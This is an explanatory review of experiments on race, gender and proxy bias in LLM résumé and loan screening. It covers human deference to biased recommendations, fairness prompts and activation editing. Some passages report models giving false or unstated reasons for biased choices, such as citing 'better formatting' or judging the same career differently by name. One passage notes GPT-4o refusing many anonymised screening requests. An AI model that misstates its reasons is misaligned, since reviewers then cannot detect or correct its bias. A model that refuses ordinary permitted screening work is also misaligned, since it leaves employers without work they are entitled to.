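A decision can still be unfair when the model mentions race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one response, it wrote "Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". Grok therefore had fewer unmentioned biases, but some of the characteristics it mentioned still influenced its decisions.

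The individual estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, about a third of the biases the researchers detected have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten résumés may also have differed in more than the intended characteristic, though a quality check removed 42% of the proposed rewrites. All the hiring tests were for a software engineering job, so they can't show whether the preference for women also holds for nurses or drivers.

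### Do models choose the better-qualified candidate?

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues tested how well models choose between two candidates when one is known to be better. They had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so the better candidate in each pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more.

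The models could also decline to choose, which was the right answer when both candidates were equally qualified. The table gives results for six of the nine models. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one change | Chose the better candidate, three changes | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
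| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

For most of the models, over 80% of errors were failures to choose, but about two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were choices of the worse candidate. Declining to choose is the safer mistake if a person then reviews the case, but it can also make a model look fair even when it isn't very useful. Llama 3.3 70B almost always declined to choose between equal candidates, but also failed to choose in many cases where one candidate was better.

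These conditions probably favour the models. Real applicants seldom differ only by an addition to one résumé, since one may have more experience and the other a better degree. A model could also do well by preferring whichever résumé listed more. On real résumés from an online forum, the models chose the better candidate about 9 percentage points less often.

Castleman and colleagues then gave equally qualified candidates names, or awards from professional associations for particular groups. When the candidates had awards, models wrongly chose a white man over an equal rival 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. Some models gave false reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

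When the models had to choose, white men again had the lowest selection rates overall, although the gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising the stronger candidate but still had unequal rates, so a model that is accurate in clear cases may still treat groups unequally in close ones. Models are also least reliable at judging qualifications when candidates are closely matched, which may happen often for a competitive job.

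### Overcorrection, useful margin or unequal treatment?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret gaps that favour women and Black applicants. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias has gone too far, which they call "over-alignment". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports an extension of the Texas teaching study to 11 models and warns against treating such gaps as a "fairness fix". In the published version of the Texas study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training but say the cause is unclear.

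These experiments test only finished models, so they can't establish that overcorrection caused the preferences. Comparisons of base and post-trained models give this explanation some support, though post-training also makes models respond more strongly to qualifications. Gao and colleagues also argue for it, reporting that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as they would if one kind of training caused both. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5. The correlation calculated from their published gaps is 0.31 across 13 models and −0.07 without GPT-3.5. The penalty for Black men that An and colleagues found is also hard to explain as an overcorrection for racism.

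An and colleagues view the gender gap more favourably, writing that GPT-3.5 could mitigate gender bias in hiring, though not necessarily racial bias. There is a reasonable argument for such a margin. If recruiters call back fewer Black applicants, as Kline and colleagues found, a model that slightly favours them could bring the final result closer to equality.

But the models' preferences are poorly suited to offsetting human discrimination. Kline and colleagues found no average gender gap among large employers, so a preference for women would not be correcting one. In Rozado's experiment, women gained most in occupations where they were already common. A few companies accounted for much of the racial discrimination that Kline and colleagues measured, but a model would apply its preference at every company that used it. Human employers also discriminate against older and disabled applicants,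 and post-training tended to make models treat them worse.

Gao and colleagues object to a preference in either direction, because a screening tool should treat people equally regardless of race or gender. This objection doesn't depend on what caused the gap. If a model accepts Ana and rejects Andrew when their records are the same, he loses an interview because of his name, even if women are worse off elsewhere. Someone who accepts deliberate preferences for disadvantaged groups could disagree, but would still need to decide which groups should benefit, in which jobs and by how much. Employers that adopt one of these models don't choose the size or direction of its preference, and both may change when they switch to the next version.

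## Do anonymised résumés and human reviewers remove the bias?

Anonymised résumés and human reviewers remove only some of the bias. A model can't respond to a name the employer has removed, but it can often infer an applicant's ethnicity or gender from languages, activities and hobbies. Whether it then treats groups differently depends on the model and the task. Human reviewers often follow biased recommendations, particularly when the candidates are about equally qualified and nothing in the résumés contradicts the model.

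### What removing the name achieves

Ana and Andrew Torres's résumés differ only in the first name, so removing it makes them the same document. A model may still summarise that document differently on different runs, but the names can no longer cause any directional bias or instability.

The employer has to remove the name before any model writes about the applicant. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles, using 40 names for each. The researchers then deleted the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the model had been given a man's or a woman's name 87.7% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for Qwen3 8B.

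The models chose different near-synonyms for men and women. All three used "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women, while GPT-4o-mini used forms of "Fachmann" more often for men. The classifier could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether such words affect hiring decisions, but an employer can avoid the risk by deleting the name before giving the résumé to a model.

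### Inferring a group from languages and hobbies

A proxy is an identity cue that remains after an employer removes names and other direct identifiers. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested proxies in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They created 100 neutral résumés without names, each for a different real job description from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men or women. For example, one version listed Mandarin and a robotics club, and another listed Tamil and classical Indian dance. All 4,000 variants kept the work history and education of the originals.

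The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models identified the intended groups with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and mistaken labels. After seeing all the additions, 32 volunteers scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

Adding only languages to the résumés was enough for Gemini 3 Flash to identify ethnicity, with a score of about 0.97. Its gender score stayed at 0.47, but rose to 0.77 when activities were also added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Clues that were weak individually therefore revealed gender when combined.

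Tan and colleagues asked each model to choose between each variant and its neutral original, in both orders, with ties allowed. With ties counted as half a win, the Chinese variants won 63% of the comparisons, the white variants 60%, the Malay variants 59% and the Indian variants 58%. All four figures exceed 50%, probably because the neutral résumé had no section on languages and interests. The variants for Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.32 among the eight groups.

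For shortlisting, the models scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 100. A version made the shortlist if no other version for that job scored higher. Chinese men again had the best average rank, and Malay women had the worst. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.3 percentage points.

Asking models to explain themselves in two or three sentences before answering didn't reliably reduce bias. The average gap between the highest and lowest groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points for choices and from 6.3 to 7.2 for shortlists. But the gap shrank in nine models and grew in nine for choices, and shrank in eight and grew in ten for shortlists. Neither pattern was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations make bias worse either.

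### Did the models respond to ethnicity or to achievements?

The added activities may not have been equally impressive. Seven of the ten sets of additions for Chinese applicants include a title such as captain, president or sergeant, compared with three for white applicants, one for Indian applicants and none for Malay applicants. A model that scored leadership highly would produce a similar ranking. Tan and colleagues argue that relevance to the job can't fully explain their results, because the ethnic order was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, but leadership could help an applicant in all three.

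A smaller test, on four models and 98 of the jobs, avoids this problem by changing only the languages. None of the 98 jobs required a particular language. All four models chose the version with Chinese languages most often, but the gap between the most and least chosen groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. This is better evidence that a proxy can affect decisions, although a model might also favour Mandarin because it is useful for business in Singapore.

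Removing the language line would not hide everyone's background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 made-up résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Every applicant's language was English, and only their community work, activities and interests varied. The models identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their success ranged from 8.6% to 69%.

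This ability hardly affected their scores, which differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first. When a tie was possible, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. Forced choices had turned slight or irrelevant preferences into an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination.

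Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain the gaps they found. The two experiments used different models, countries and cues, so each result could be right for its own setting.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Anonymisation can't equalise selection rates if groups differ in education or experience. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, propose a way to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of proxies for gender and race. They count education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. They used US population statistics to invent 60,884 résumés for five occupations, in which these four attributes vary with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers.

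Their method divides the total difference in average scores into three parts:

total difference = part through qualifications + part through proxies + direct part

Suppose men average 74 and women 70. If men had women's education and experience but kept their own names and states, their average would fall to 71, so 3 points of the gap run through qualifications. Giving them women's names and states as well lowers the average to 69, so another 2 points run through proxies. Women's actual average is 70, which leaves a direct part of −1 in women's favour:

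74 − 70 = 3 + 2 − 1

The order of the changes can affect the result, so the researchers average over both orders. They can't observe the imagined men with women's qualifications, so they estimate these men's scores from the other résumés.

The tests covered models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with résumés as text, as images, and as images with a computer-generated photo. This gave 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and protected characteristic (gender or race).

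| Pattern in the scores | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Significant parts through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Significant part through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Significant part through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect parts cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Significant direct part, although the résumé has no photo and doesn't state the group | 49 of 80 |

An audit of average scores alone would miss the six cases in which opposite effects cancel out. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct part in 8 of 20 comparisons, so employers that use models to read résumé images should remove photos as well as names.

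The 49 cases are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred gender or race from details such as names and then used it directly. But if a model infers gender from a name, the effect runs through the name and should count as indirect. One possible explanation is that the researchers merged the categories of variables with many values, probably including names, so their estimates may have counted some of what a specific name conveyed as a direct effect.

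The division also depends on which items count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other classifications are possible. For example, a home state may matter for a job that requires a local licence, and years of experience may partly reflect who took time off to look after children.

### When a proxy is also experience

Some résumé items are qualifications that also hint at a candidate's race or gender, such as the professional awards that Castleman and colleagues used for this purpose.

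Ana Torres's time as treasurer of a women's accounting society is another example. It suggests that she is a woman, but it also shows that an organisation trusted her with its accounts, which matters for a payroll job. If the employer deletes it from her résumé, she loses this evidence, while a man who was treasurer of a general accounting society keeps his because nothing in it suggests his gender. Deleting every proxy could therefore disadvantage the people it is meant to protect.

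Changing the line to "treasurer of a professional accounting society" would keep most of the evidence and remove the hint. Rewording takes more care than deleting a name, and it still loses some information, such as the society's size or reputation. Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from the college an applicant attended, so rewording can't remove every clue. Deleting items with no bearing on the job, such as most hobbies, loses little useful information.

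### How closely people follow a biased model

Employers often rely on a person to check the model's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people they recruited online in the United States. The analysis covers 1,526 decisions about candidates for 16 jobs, eight of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status, such as housekeeper.

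In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants chose without AI in the first round, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AI recommendations in random order.

The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate bias on tests of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan studied earlier, and also simulated it in the opposite direction. Under severe bias, the AI recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates, and the estimated probability that participants chose more white candidates than candidates from the other group.

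| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
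| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly but still followed it most of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

Familiar stereotypes may be easier to resist. Among people who said the recommendations weren't important to them, severe bias that matched stereotypes about race and status changed the probability by an average of only 4 percentage points, compared with 49 points for severe bias in the opposite direction. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs a separate test.

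The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters defer to a model. The main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI to break a tie quickly without choosing a worse candidate. The participants also weren't selected for recruiting experience, and they weren't especially careful reviewers. The researchers excluded 15% of the original rounds because participants had picked the unqualified candidate.

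Some participants took an Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task that WEAT imitates, before choosing candidates rather than afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that went against stereotypes, such as choosing Black candidates for high-status jobs, about 13 percentage points more often. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The result justifies further study of reminders about bias, but it doesn't show that taking such a test protects people from a biased model.

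### Evidence from recruiters

Professionals follow recommendations less closely, but that doesn't make them good at filtering out bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a system that favoured men and Germans. Both systems were small statistical models rather than language models.

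The researchers told participants whether the system took gender and nationality into account, and showed how much each characteristic contributed to its advice. Participants still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Even when the system clearly preferred an applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. They showed no such preference when using the fair system, and favoured men when using the discriminatory one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

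Data from a real recruitment service give a somewhat better picture of human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search CVs without seeing names, photos, birth dates or gender. Recruiters could choose whether to look at an AI's list of suggested candidates before searching. The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's.

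The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions, 0.81 for the people recruiters contacted without using the AI's list, and 0.85 for those they contacted after looking at it. Women were therefore underrepresented even though the recruiters couldn't see anyone's name. This doesn't prove discrimination, because the ratio is based on all available CVs, including those of people who don't suit the vacancy.

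Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI produced fairer lists together than either did alone. But recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's suggestions were also more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them, at 0.71, which implies about 0.68 for the others. That 0.03 difference is most of the 0.04 gap between the two groups of recruiters, so much of the apparent benefit may come from differences between the vacancies.

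### When a reviewer can catch the bias

A reviewer has a good chance of catching a biased recommendation when the résumés clearly contradict it, for example if the model ranks an accountant with no payroll experience above one who has run a payroll for ten years. The reviewer needs the full résumés and the job's criteria, because a summary may leave out the fact that matters. Judging the candidates before seeing the model's choice would probably also help, although none of these experiments tested this.

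When candidates are equally qualified, a reviewer can't tell from one case whether the model consistently favours men. To find out, the reviewer needs selection rates by group and the results of paired-résumé tests. Rerunning the model can flag cases for review where its answer changes between runs, but it can't reveal a consistent preference.

Reviewers also need to see some of the people the model rejected. If it forwards 50 of 600 applicants, a reviewer who checks only those 50 can't rescue a good candidate it rejected. In interviews after Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the professionals who took part asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so reviewers need permission to disagree with the model as well as information.

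Anonymisation can make it harder to monitor for bias. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep it from influencing recruiters, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names. An employer can avoid this problem by storing demographic data separately, where auditors can use it but the model and the recruiters can't.

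## Do fairness instructions and edits to a model's activations work?

Fairness instructions sometimes reduce bias, but an instruction that works in one prompt can fail once the employer adds a few details about the company. In one set of hiring tests, researchers reduced bias more consistently by editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. However, employers can make these edits only if they have the model's parameters, and researchers have tested them on decisions about people rather than summaries of people.

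### Early success with instructions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to make a job offer, grant a visa or approve a loan. Each prompt described a person in about a paragraph and asked for a yes or no. Without a fairness instruction, Claude favoured women and non-white people over white men, and disfavoured people over 60.

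The researchers measured this with a discrimination score, the difference in the log odds of a "yes" between a group and 60-year-old white men. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. They then added various statements to the prompts, including one that said the law forbids considering protected characteristics and another that asked the model to imagine a profile with those characteristics removed. With either statement, the average score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%.

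Tamkin and colleagues also compared the new decisions with the original ones, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would score 0 too. The correlation was about 0.92, which suggests that the instructions removed most of the bias without changing the decisions much. The researchers cautioned that results might differ for longer documents, such as résumés.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) adapted the same 70 scenarios for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch. The best instruction combined equality rules, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average, a much weaker result than for Claude 2.0. Across all the instructions, the gap shrank by an average of 15% when the prompt stated a person's gender and background, but only 9% when a name suggested them, as on most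 résumés.

### Adding details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in prompts more like those an employer might write. They took 111 IT résumés from the collection Veldanda and colleagues had used for their summaries, and varied the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white men or women. Eight models then decided whether to interview each candidate. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four were open (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

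Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs on equal opportunity that warned against favouring any group. Karvonen and Marks averaged the results over all four.

With a simple prompt, the callback gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and Mistral's gap rose from about 2 points to 11. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

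It was hard to predict which details would matter. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, Meta's details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The gaps were similar after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were responsible.

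The simple test may also have hidden a preference that already existed, because the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in it. Suppose a favoured name multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5. If the model accepts 95% of other candidates, the favoured group's rate is:

0.95 / 0.05 × 1.5 = 28.5, and 28.5 / 29.5 = 96.6%

The gap is only 1.6 points. If the model accepts 40% of other candidates, the same preference produces a gap of 10 points:

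0.40 / 0.60 × 1.5 = 1, and 1 / 2 = 50%

This probably explains only part of the change. Mistral's average acceptance rate was 87% with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. A preference strong enough to cause an 11-point gap at 40% would cause about a 5-point gap at 87%, but the researchers observed only about 2 points. The added details therefore seem to have both strengthened the preference and made it easier to see. Either way, an employer that interviews few applicants learns little from a test in which nearly everyone passes.

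The realistic prompts still lacked the detailed job description that most employers would include. They mentioned only "mid-level information technology roles", for example, so the models had few job requirements to judge candidates against. More specific criteria might have reduced the influence of names, but Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

### College names and stated reasons

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's details in the prompt, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges despite the anti-bias instructions. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but the colleges' names could still suggest things other than race.

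Karvonen and Marks found no sign of these preferences in the models' explanations. Neither a keyword search nor a review of the reasoning by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one case, Claude called a long career in government and military IT transferable when the candidate was Tamika Williams, but cited the same background as a reason to reject Todd Baker. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar unmentioned biases in a wider range of decisions.

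### Newer tests of fairness instructions

Later experiments also give mixed results. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On a scale from 1 to 10, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. When the models were told to disregard the candidate's name and gender, the difference was still 0.14.

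The reduction was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the instruction had no effect. The 95% confidence interval included both a small increase in the gap and a reduction of 0.07 points, which is over 40% of the original gap. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording of the instruction. Removing the name eliminated the gap, but GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

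*RupeeBias* (2026) reports that a fairness instruction usually reduced bias in models' salary estimates for people in India. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest relative improvements when the prompts were in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. But the instruction made GLM 5.1 more biased in both English and Hinglish, so an employer can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

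Asking for reasons can also change how many people a model accepts. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, but neither that nor a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion reliably reduced gender bias. The researchers calculated bias from p-values, which don't measure the size of a gap, so their results are weak evidence about how much each prompt changed the gap.

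More precise instructions may work better. Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that an instruction to be fair relies on the model's own understanding of bias. They developed prompts based on an explicit definition of which differences a decision should ignore. These prompts consistently reduced bias on a range of tests, whereas general instructions did not. The result suggests that some failures come from vague wording, but it doesn't show that the prompts would still work under the changes of context that Karvonen and Marks tested.

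### Editing activations step by step

Researchers can instruct a model to ignore a characteristic, or they can edit the numbers that represent it. For each word or part of a word, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that differed between groups and set it to a neutral value, a method they call affine concept editing.

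They first used Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios to collect activations for contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of men and of women. At each layer, they averaged each group's activations and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the resulting vector to a length of 1. This gave a direction, u, along which the two groups differed.

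An activation's component along u is the sum of the products of their matching entries, written v · u. The neutral value, b, is halfway between the two group averages' components. The edit replaces each activation v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with equal standard deviations. The average is (10, 5) for men and (4, −3) for women. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The men's average has a component along u of 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, and the women's has a component of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so b = 5, halfway between them.

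Now suppose the same résumé produces (9, 2) under the name Andrew Torres and (6, −2) under the name Ana. Their components along u are 7 and 2, so the edit gives:

- Andrew: (9, 2) − (7 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 0.4)
- Ana: (6, −2) − (2 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 0.4)

The two activations are now identical, so later calculations can't treat Ana and Andrew differently. In a real model, the two versions also differ in other directions, so some bias may remain. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

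Setting the component to 0 would also make Ana's and Andrew's activations identical, but in this example 0 is typical of women rather than halfway between the groups. In early tests, this simpler method worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit changed

With the edit, the open models' callback gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. This held with both Meta's and General Motors' details, with the limit to the top 10%, and on the résumés that mentioned a college but no name. The researchers had found the race direction using different texts that contained no such college cues, so the college result supports their view that the models were responding at least partly to race, not just to a college's reputation.

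The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to check whether the edit damaged the models' general abilities. The table shows the results and the average share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic hiring tests.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
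| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the racial and gender gaps were both 12 points, raising every group to the rate for Black women would increase the average by 12 points, 6 for each gap. The edit probably also made this model less strict. With the simple prompts, acceptance changed by no more than 1.8 points.

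An MMLU score also doesn't show whether an edited model can still identify the stronger candidate. An employer could check this with Castleman and colleagues' test, in which one candidate is clearly better qualified.

### Race subspaces in Gemma and Llama

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in a smaller study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on invented applicants for jobs and university places. Each job profile gave only a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. Gemma favoured white and Asian names, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino names in hiring.

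Their bias score measures how much a model's decisions on the same profile vary across Asian, Black, Latino and white names. Each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0. The score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A model that always accepted two groups and rejected the other two would score 50, the maximum.

Nguyen and Tan looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together represent race. They ran the model on two profiles with different names and replaced part of one profile's activation with the same part of the other's. They used training to find the part whose replacement made the model decide as if the name had changed. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, and replacing it gave the expected decision in up to 85% of tests.

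To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average across applicants. They also tried deleting the values. The table compares these edits with fairness instructions for Gemma's hiring decisions.

| Remedy | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 64% |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 20.34 | 44% |
| Same instruction, adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | 28% |
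| Instruction to disregard affirmative action | 0 | 0% |
| Averaging the race subspace | 5.31 | 67% |
| Deleting the race subspace | 0 | 0% |

A bias score of 0 doesn't show that a model is fair if it has rejected everyone. Most of the instructions caused the opposite problem in Llama, which accepted nearly all applicants. Averaging the subspace was the most reliable way to reduce bias in Gemma, cutting it by 37% to 57%, with the larger reduction in university admissions. In Llama, it reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

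The subspace also transferred poorly to other prompts. One that the researchers found using admissions still reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging the subspace lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the model's entire activation at that layer did almost as well, at 5.05, so the improvement didn't depend on finding the part that represents race.

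### Why one edit transferred better than the other

Karvonen and Marks compared average activations across varied scenarios, without using the models' decisions. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce the decisions a model made with a particular prompt format. They also took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the answer, where information about race may be mixed with the decision. A subspace that works when the facts are in a paragraph may therefore fail when the same facts are in a list.

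The size of the edit may matter too. Nguyen and Tan replaced about a quarter of the dimensions of Gemma's activation at one position and layer, which could have removed information about qualifications as well as race. Karvonen and Marks changed only one direction for each characteristic, but did so throughout the text and the network. Their models were also much larger (12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 3 billion) and may represent race more consistently.

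These explanations are plausible but untested, because neither team ran both methods on the same models and prompts. The tests also differed, since Karvonen and Marks compared two racial groups and changed mainly the context around a résumé, while Nguyen and Tan compared four groups and changed how the prompt presented the applicant. No one appears to have published an independent replication of Karvonen and Marks's edit on résumés, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for other occupations and formats.

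### Information about race can remain when decisions are equal

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B, with each pair differing only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew through most of the network, then shrank sharply in the last layer.

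Tripathy and Buckmann then tried to induce bias by adding this difference to white applicants' activations. In some middle layers, a large enough addition turned almost all of the 32 approvals they tested into rejections. Moving Black applicants' activations in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, Black applicants' approvals changed the most. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less influence, so a change of name alone didn't explain the effect.

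This could help explain why a model that passes a simple fairness test becomes biased when the prompt changes, because the information about race is still available. But the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary prompt would have such a large effect. To reverse nearly all the approvals, the researchers added as much as 40 times the average difference between the groups at that layer, far more than a change of name would normally produce.

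### Limits of editing activations

An employer can edit a model's activations only if it has access to the model's weights (its parameters). It can do this with open models such as Gemma and Mistral, but not with GPT, Claude or Gemini when it only exchanges text with them. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested the edit only on their four open models, although the commercial models also showed bias. The developers of commercial models could use the method. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes activation engineering as newer and less widely adopted than other remedies.

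Someone must also decide in advance which groups to protect and collect contrasting examples for each. Karvonen and Marks's edit covers bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. It does not directly protect against bias by age or disability, which post-training worsened in other experiments, or against biases nobody has thought to test.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing a characteristic from a model's activations doesn't guarantee fairness, because the characteristic can be entangled with information that the task requires. For example, removing a direction that separates men from women might also remove some of what Ana Torres's work for a women's accounting society shows about her experience. The paper also warns that removing too little gives a false sense of protection.

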